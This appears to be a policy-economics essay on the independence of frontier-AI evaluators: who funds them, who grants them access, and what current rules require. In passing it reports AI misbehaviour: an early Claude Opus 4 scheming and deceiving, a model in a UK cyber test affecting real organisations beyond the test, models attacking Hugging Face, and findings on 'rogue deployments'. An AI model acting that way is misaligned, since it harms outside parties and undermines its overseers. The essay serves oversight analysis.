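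Readers did learn something from the new arrangement. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

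Before METR got this access, its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published two versions of that review and explained how they differed. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

### An evaluator on the developer's payroll

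Anthropic also has a commercial evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that Anthropic is paying the firm that will judge it, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

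A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets that standard. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would make up only about 0.3% of that revenue each year. Faculty is much smaller and could come to depend on the contract even if its parent does not. Anthropic and Accenture also formed a joint group in December 2025 to bring Claude models to Accenture's clients, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture therefore earns money from the adoption of the product it evaluates.

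### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of a government department. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers to give access voluntarily. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only by colours, so the public learned that some model had failed a test but not which developer had made it.

The institute has since become more open. On 4 August 2026 it reported on a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The report was awkward for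 the institute as well as for Anthropic, because giving models internet access had been the institute's standard practice, which it has now dropped.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing an agreement, because anyone could download them. CAISI found that they lagged behind American models and were much easier to manipulate, and the commerce secretary presented the results as evidence of American dominance. The evaluation resembles an unsolicited rating, except that the department that published it also promotes competing American products.

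### Apollo Research and Gray Swan

Apollo Research, a London organisation that began on philanthropic grants, looks for deception in AI models. Some of its findings reach the public through the developer. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before release. Anthropic also chose how to present Apollo's verdict in the card.

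Gray Swan, an American security company, pays members of the public to break AI systems. In a 2025 contest that the UK institute helped organise, participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into violating their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks such attacks, so a developer's bad result may bring it a customer. That gives it an interest in finding faults, whereas the usual worry is that certifiers have an interest in overlooking them.

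| Evaluator | Where the money comes from | How it gets access | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Invitation | Five in pilot assessments |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic, and Accenture's own investment | Contract | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Voluntary agreement | Several, including Anthropic |
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Agreement, or download | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek |
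| Apollo Research | Philanthropic grants at first | Invitation | Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Gray Swan | Contest sponsors and software customers | Sponsorship, or public access | Developers of the 22 agents in its 2025 contest |

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Outsiders do not always know who is paying an AI evaluator. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The problems had to stay secret because a model that has trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the mathematics. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

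On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, and Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about that support. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had most of the solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

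Epoch then prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This result does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But the benchmark was less useful as evidence, because nobody outside the two organisations could have known in December that the company reporting the record also owned the test.

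Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch receives. They include $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and an earlier $70,000 from it for FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropic money can also have ties to developers.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

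Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns millions of these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that LMArena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

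If a developer submits 27 equally good versions to LMArena, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring version will score about 20 points too high on average. A developer that submits only one version gets no such advantage. Counting only votes cast after the release removes this bias, but the developer can still learn from the earlier votes which style of answer voters prefer and release the version that has it.

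The large developers also received more of the Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%, an average of about 0.4% each. In their experiments, training on more Arena data improved a model's results on Arena-style questions by up to 112%.

LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public, that any provider could submit as many versions as it wanted, and that it wasn't unfair to the others if some submitted more. It disputed several of the figures and pointed out that the 112% came from a fixed set of questions, not the live ranking. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. But LMArena's reply addressed only whether the rules were fair to developers. People choosing a model from the ranking needed to know how many versions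 a provider had tested to get each score, and the ranking did not show this.

In April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena's leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The site began as a university project, but later that year it raised $100 million from investors and started selling evaluations to developers, so the companies it ranks are now also its potential customers.

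### What the rules require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes their commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also promised that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim for a review by an independent board committee.

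The companies will hire the auditors, so they will choose them and presumably pay them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date is set by which the auditors must finish. None of the dated commitments requires them to publish anything. Anthropic has described its pledge as working with independent "auditors or evaluators", so it could probably meet the December deadline with the evaluators it already has.

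Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so tighter requirements could bring it business. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, should know the problem from finance, since he led the SEC, which oversees the rating agencies, from 2017 to 2020.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but the code is the main way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause harm on a very large scale, in addition to testing the models themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified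 evaluator and found none. A public call lasting 20 business days counts as such a search.

Under the code, the developer appoints the evaluator and normally pays. It must also give the AI Office any reports the evaluators have produced, as far as confidentiality allows, so the regulator may see findings that the public does not. After releasing a model, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to it. This opens the model to evaluators the developer has not hired, although it still sets the criteria for applicants.

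The AI Act itself goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model on its own initiative and appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. When it appoints the experts, the developer neither selects nor hires the evaluator. This comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, in which the researchers assigned the pollution auditors and paid them from a central fund. But the Commission would use this power in particular cases, not as a routine check on every model.

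California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report with each new frontier model how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain what kind of material they removed. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the same approach.

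| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | No dated commitment to publish |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer | At most a summary |
| Commission evaluation under the AI Act | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Whatever the Commission publishes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Left open | How far outsiders took part |

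An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Under that bill too, the developer would have picked the auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

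## Which model fits AI evaluators

Almost all of these rules let the developer choose who tests its models, much as an issuer chooses its rating agency. Frenkel's model, in which a few repeat clients learn which certifier is lenient, fits evaluators that sell services to developers. Grant-funded evaluators are closer to Bar-Isaac and Deb's agent, which deals with one audience in private and publishes for another. In both cases, much depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a favour, which varies widely with the kind of claim the evaluator is checking.

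### Few developers, frequent dealings

METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers, and few other companies train frontier models. If an evaluator's business were split equally among five developers, each would account for 20% of it. Moody's was less dependent on its clients in structured finance, where its ten largest issuers together accounted for about 22% of the business it rated.

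Developers also return to evaluators often. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between model releases at the leading labs at about two months. In the bond illustration, leniency was profitable once a client had more than ten further bonds to certify. At this pace, a developer would have ten more models ready in under two years.

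Outside evaluators are scarce too. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own work. The same outside evaluators recur across developers. This probably gives the best-known ones some bargaining power, because a developer that dropped METR would struggle to find a replacement with the same standing.

### Access in place of a fee

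In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI also approves the participating staff and decides on every request for further access.

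The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second. Rating agencies were in the same position when a bank had another deal coming, and the incentive to please the client exists even if the client doesn't pay.

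AVERI, an auditing institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, is in a similar situation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, and took no pay for an audit of Google DeepMind. But it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

The threat of losing access can influence an evaluator more than the threat of losing a fee influences an auditor. An auditor that loses one client can earn fees from others, but an evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model cannot get it from anyone else. In another way access has less influence, because it is useful to an evaluator mainly for learning something and telling people about it, while a fee keeps its value however bad the work was. An evaluator that softened every finding to keep its access would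 soon have little to show its donors.

A developer can also narrow access without withdrawing it. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), published less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI reduced the pilot's scope. Apollo may now be unable to establish whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. A certifier in Frenkel's model risks its reputation by passing a product it knows to be bad. An evaluator with too little access never learns whether the product is bad, so it can write an honest report that gives readers very little information.

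### What the public cannot see

Until recently, most outside evaluators did not see developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). They usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

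Working inside the company solves this problem but widens the gap between what evaluators and readers know. Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. These arrangements resemble the case of separate observation in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model.

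The developer also sees how an evaluator responds to comments on a draft. An evaluator that softens a sentence on request could gain a private reputation for leniency without ever passing a dangerous model. Disclosing such changes reduces this risk. After reviewing OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed one reference at OpenAI's request, explained what the reference was about, and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers then knew roughly as much about METR's flexibility as OpenAI did.

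### How likely a favour is to come out

The rule of thumb for the number of clients is that leniency is profitable when a certifier has fewer than *r* / (*d* × *s*) equal clients. Suppose again that a favour raises the chance of keeping a client by 50 percentage points (*r* = 0.5), and that exposure has probability *d* and is ruinous (*s* = 1).

An evaluator with donors has less to gain from doing a developer a favour. If only half of its funding and standing depends on access to developers, a favour protects only that half, but the evaluator still loses everything if the favour is exposed. The threshold is then half as high.

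| Chance that a favour comes out | Leniency pays with fewer developers than this, if everything depends on access | The same, if half depends on access |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 25 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 |
| 7% | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With five developers, evaluators with and without grants both gain from leniency if the chance of exposure is 1%, and neither gains if it is 30%. Grants affect whether leniency benefits the evaluator only when the chance is between 5% and 10%. The problem is worse when clients are unequal, because an evaluator has more reason to favour a large one. If one developer accounts for 40% of what an evaluator without grants depends on, the evaluator gains from favouring that developer as long as the chance of exposure is no more than 20%.

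Nobody knows how likely a lenient evaluation is to be exposed, but the chance must differ greatly between kinds of claim. Thousands of people can test a released model, so an evaluator that understated the model's hacking ability would probably be found out within months. Four months after OpenAI announced a score for o3, Epoch AI published a much lower one for the released version. Claims about a company's monitoring, or about a model it never releases, are much harder to check. A false one would be exposed only by a leak, an accident or another evaluator with the same access. As evaluators move inside the developers, they are taking on more of these claims, where leniency is least likely to be discovered.

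The public learns only slowly from accidents whether an evaluator is strict. Suppose that 1% of the models cleared by a strict evaluator go badly wrong, and 3% of those cleared by a lax one. Five developers that each release a model every two months produce 30 a year. A lax evaluator that cleared all 30 would have a 40% chance of a year without a failure. If the public had started out 60% confident that the evaluator was strict, such a year would raise its confidence to 73%. The public must also connect a failure with the evaluator's verdict. It could hardly blame an evaluator that had tested only the final version of a model for an accident during development.

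### Several evaluators at once

Developers use several evaluators at once. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. In Bouvard and Levy's model, each certifier is less strict when a client uses several, because a weak product has to get past them all.

That result assumes that the certifiers test the same thing, and AI evaluators mostly don't. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's pilot, in which METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, Apollo asks whether models could secretly work against their developers, Goodfire analyses the models' internals, and Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests. One group's report will seldom show that another was too lenient, so adding evaluators raises the chance of exposure much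 less than it would if they all tested the same thing. The developer can also drop one of them and still say that outsiders check its work. Some deliberate overlap would help, such as requiring two groups to judge the same monitoring system separately.

### Demand that comes from rules

The more rules require outside checks, the more valuable an evaluator's approval becomes, however accurate the evaluator is. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose findings can support a company in civil lawsuits. California's SB 813 lets the state designate verifiers but doesn't require developers to use one. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a version of that bill that would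 have shielded certified developers from tort liability (lawsuits over harm).

A verdict that protects a company in court is close to a regulatory licence, and the rules could attract firms that mainly want to supply it cheaply. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Sullivan's firm would benefit from such rules, but the economic argument is sound, because buyers who only need a signature have no reason to pay for rigour. Hunt's point about new products also applies, because a firm that has never audited an AI developer has no reputation in that market to lose.

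Illinois requires its auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. This rules out an auditor that a developer partly owns, but the developer still hires the auditor and can look for another the next year.

### Why developers might prevail

Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with issuer-pays ratings before 2008 and argue that evaluators have reason to be lenient to win repeat business. They add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. LawAI warns that under most current proposals, developers will choose and pay the verifiers, so competition between verifiers may lower standards.

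Gyges (2026) argues more bluntly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not one, because it is too small and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's conclusions, but METR's place inside the company still depends on a voluntary commitment.

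Some evaluators have even more to gain from a developer's goodwill. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a sale at that price would be worth far more than any audit fee.

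Reputation may deter the worst failures least. An evaluator can't lose more than everything it has, so *s* never exceeds 1, however much damage a model does. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no donors, courts or customers left to impose even that loss. Public reputation can therefore guard against catastrophe only if smaller failures come first and people trace them to the evaluator's judgement. This argument is the hardest to answer, and it doesn't depend on fees.

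### Why the public might prevail

The best evidence on the other side is that METR has kept its access despite criticizing AI companies. In a 2026 study carried out with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run for their own purposes. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* adds that a METR researcher placed inside Anthropic found weaknesses there that models could exploit. METR also faulted Anthropic's risk report in May. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access in October, and OpenAI brought it in a month later.

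In the rule of thumb, *r* may be close to zero or even negative for METR. A developer that wants to convince governments and the public needs an evaluator with a reputation for saying unwelcome things. This is the traditional argument about issuers and rating agencies. Kalkar and colleagues describe the developers' commitments of September 2026 as a response to growing public and political pressure. While that pressure lasts, expelling a critic would hurt a developer's credibility. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one unusually well-known evaluator over a few months, and a small firm hoping for its first contract might be treated quite differently.

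Apollo Research's complaint about its OpenAI pilot supports the same side. Apollo made it while the work was still under way, when it had the most to lose by annoying OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of the pilot is OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Donors provide a further check because they stand in for a public that would otherwise free-ride. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI's backers include current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, who would be hard to fool because, as Brundage put it, they "know where the bodies are buried". However, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the money comes from a small set of recurring sources, so a grant-funded evaluator also has few clients, namely its donors. If they expect alarming findings, the evaluator could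 end up like Morris's adviser, who gives bad advice to avoid looking biased. METR agreed with Anthropic in October that the risk was low, which suggests that this has not happened to METR.

Evaluators' staff could make them stricter or more lenient. Researchers who join a watchdog would presumably leave if it became a rubber stamp, but some may hope to work for a developer later. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

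### Where the comparison with bond ratings fails

Nobody pays more for a certified AI model the way investors pay more for an AAA bond. In nearly all of the reputation models, that higher price gives the client a reason to seek a certificate and gives the certifier something to lose when trust falls. A favourable risk assessment benefits an AI developer mostly politically, through fewer demands for regulation or a better defence after an accident. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for a lenient evaluator, but also less reason to hire any evaluator.

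This may change. Brundage told Fortune that large companies buying AI models might demand audits, and that insurers or investors could force AI companies to get them. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company. Public benchmarks already work more like ratings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark scores as a guide to qualities that users cannot judge for themselves, and argues that scores influence customers' choices and investment. A high place on a leaderboard thus resembles an AAA rating much more than a report on whether a company could lose control of its models does.

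A developer may also not know how dangerous its own model is. Frenkel's mechanism requires clients to recognise when a certifier has been lenient with them. A client that knows no more than the public learns little about the certifier's leniency from a pass, and developers are usually in this position when an evaluator tests a new model for hidden abilities.

A developer knows much more about its safeguards. Anthropic knew which examples of weak monitoring it had left out of its public risk report and could judge how METR treated them. The move to embedded assessments makes Frenkel's model more relevant because evaluators will spend more time on matters the developer already understands.

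A developer that doesn't know its model's dangers also has a good reason to want strict tests, because it bears the consequences. Its interests differ from the public's mainly over what gets published. When Bar-Isaac and Deb's model is applied to ratings, the client wants leniency in private and the public wants strictness in public. An AI developer may instead want rigorous private tests and a mild public report, which an evaluator could provide by choosing which findings to emphasise, without weakening any test.

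Many evaluators also write reports instead of issuing passes. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and criticised its evidence in the same document, which a letter grade could not have conveyed. A report gives reasons that other experts can examine, but it is harder to prove wrong than a grade, because an evaluator can be lenient in its choice of scope or wording. No one can test evaluators as Molé wanted to test rating agencies, by comparing thousands of verdicts with what happened afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers' findings to count as evidence, with regulators and courts deciding what follows from them. Laws that reward a certificate would push evaluators back towards issuing passes and fails.

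### What the remedies would change

Assigning evaluators to developers, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution auditors, would have the largest effect in the models. If a developer has no say in who tests its next model, an evaluator cannot win repeat business by doing it a favour, and *r* falls to zero. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separately governed administrator choose the verifier, and that a developer be able to object only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications.

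Assigning evaluators would not be enough, because they would still need the developer to give them access to its systems. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access and that evaluators be allowed to report that the evidence was insufficient. A developer could then no longer get a clean result by withholding information. This would address the problem Apollo has described at OpenAI.

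Pooled funding has support from both the industry and its critics. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for both pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and would rotate those who worked with a single company.

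How an evaluator is selected matters more than where its money comes from. METR already takes no money from developers, so paying it from a pool would barely change its incentives if developers still controlled access. A pool would remove a large direct payment to Accenture, but Accenture would still sell Anthropic's models to clients. A voluntary pool would also be open to pressure. If five companies paid into it, any of them could threaten to stop, and the fund would be in the same position as an evaluator with five clients. Kalkar and colleagues point to the board that oversees American auditors, which collects compulsory fees from listed companies.

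A right to publish would raise the chance of exposure and bring evaluators closer to common observation. Full publication is unlikely, because some findings would help attackers or competitors. The terms of the OpenAI pilot are a partial substitute. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were sound. Readers still have to trust METR, but they do not have to rely on Anthropic's account of what is missing.

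Publishing evaluation reports could hurt strict evaluators if developers still choose who evaluates them. In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier loses applicants when everyone knows how accurate it is. Similarly, a developer could read the published reports and pick the most lenient evaluator. The public would notice this only if it also knew which evaluators the developer had turned down.

Disclosure of all engagements would supply that information. Suppose a developer can privately approach four evaluators, each of which would clear a dangerous model 30% of the time. If it can publish only favourable results, it has a 76% chance of having at least one. If it must list all four engagements and their outcomes, one favourable report beside three unfavourable ones would not be convincing. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators record their plan before testing and justify any later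 change, which would make it harder to drop an awkward question halfway through. Transluce has promised a more limited disclosure, a public list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance to licensed verifiers. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose money on claims even if nobody criticised its assessment. This makes the penalty for leniency much more certain for ordinary accidents. It does less for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot pay out more than it owns. Koivula and Tlaie also note that the global scale of some AI risks makes them difficult to insure.
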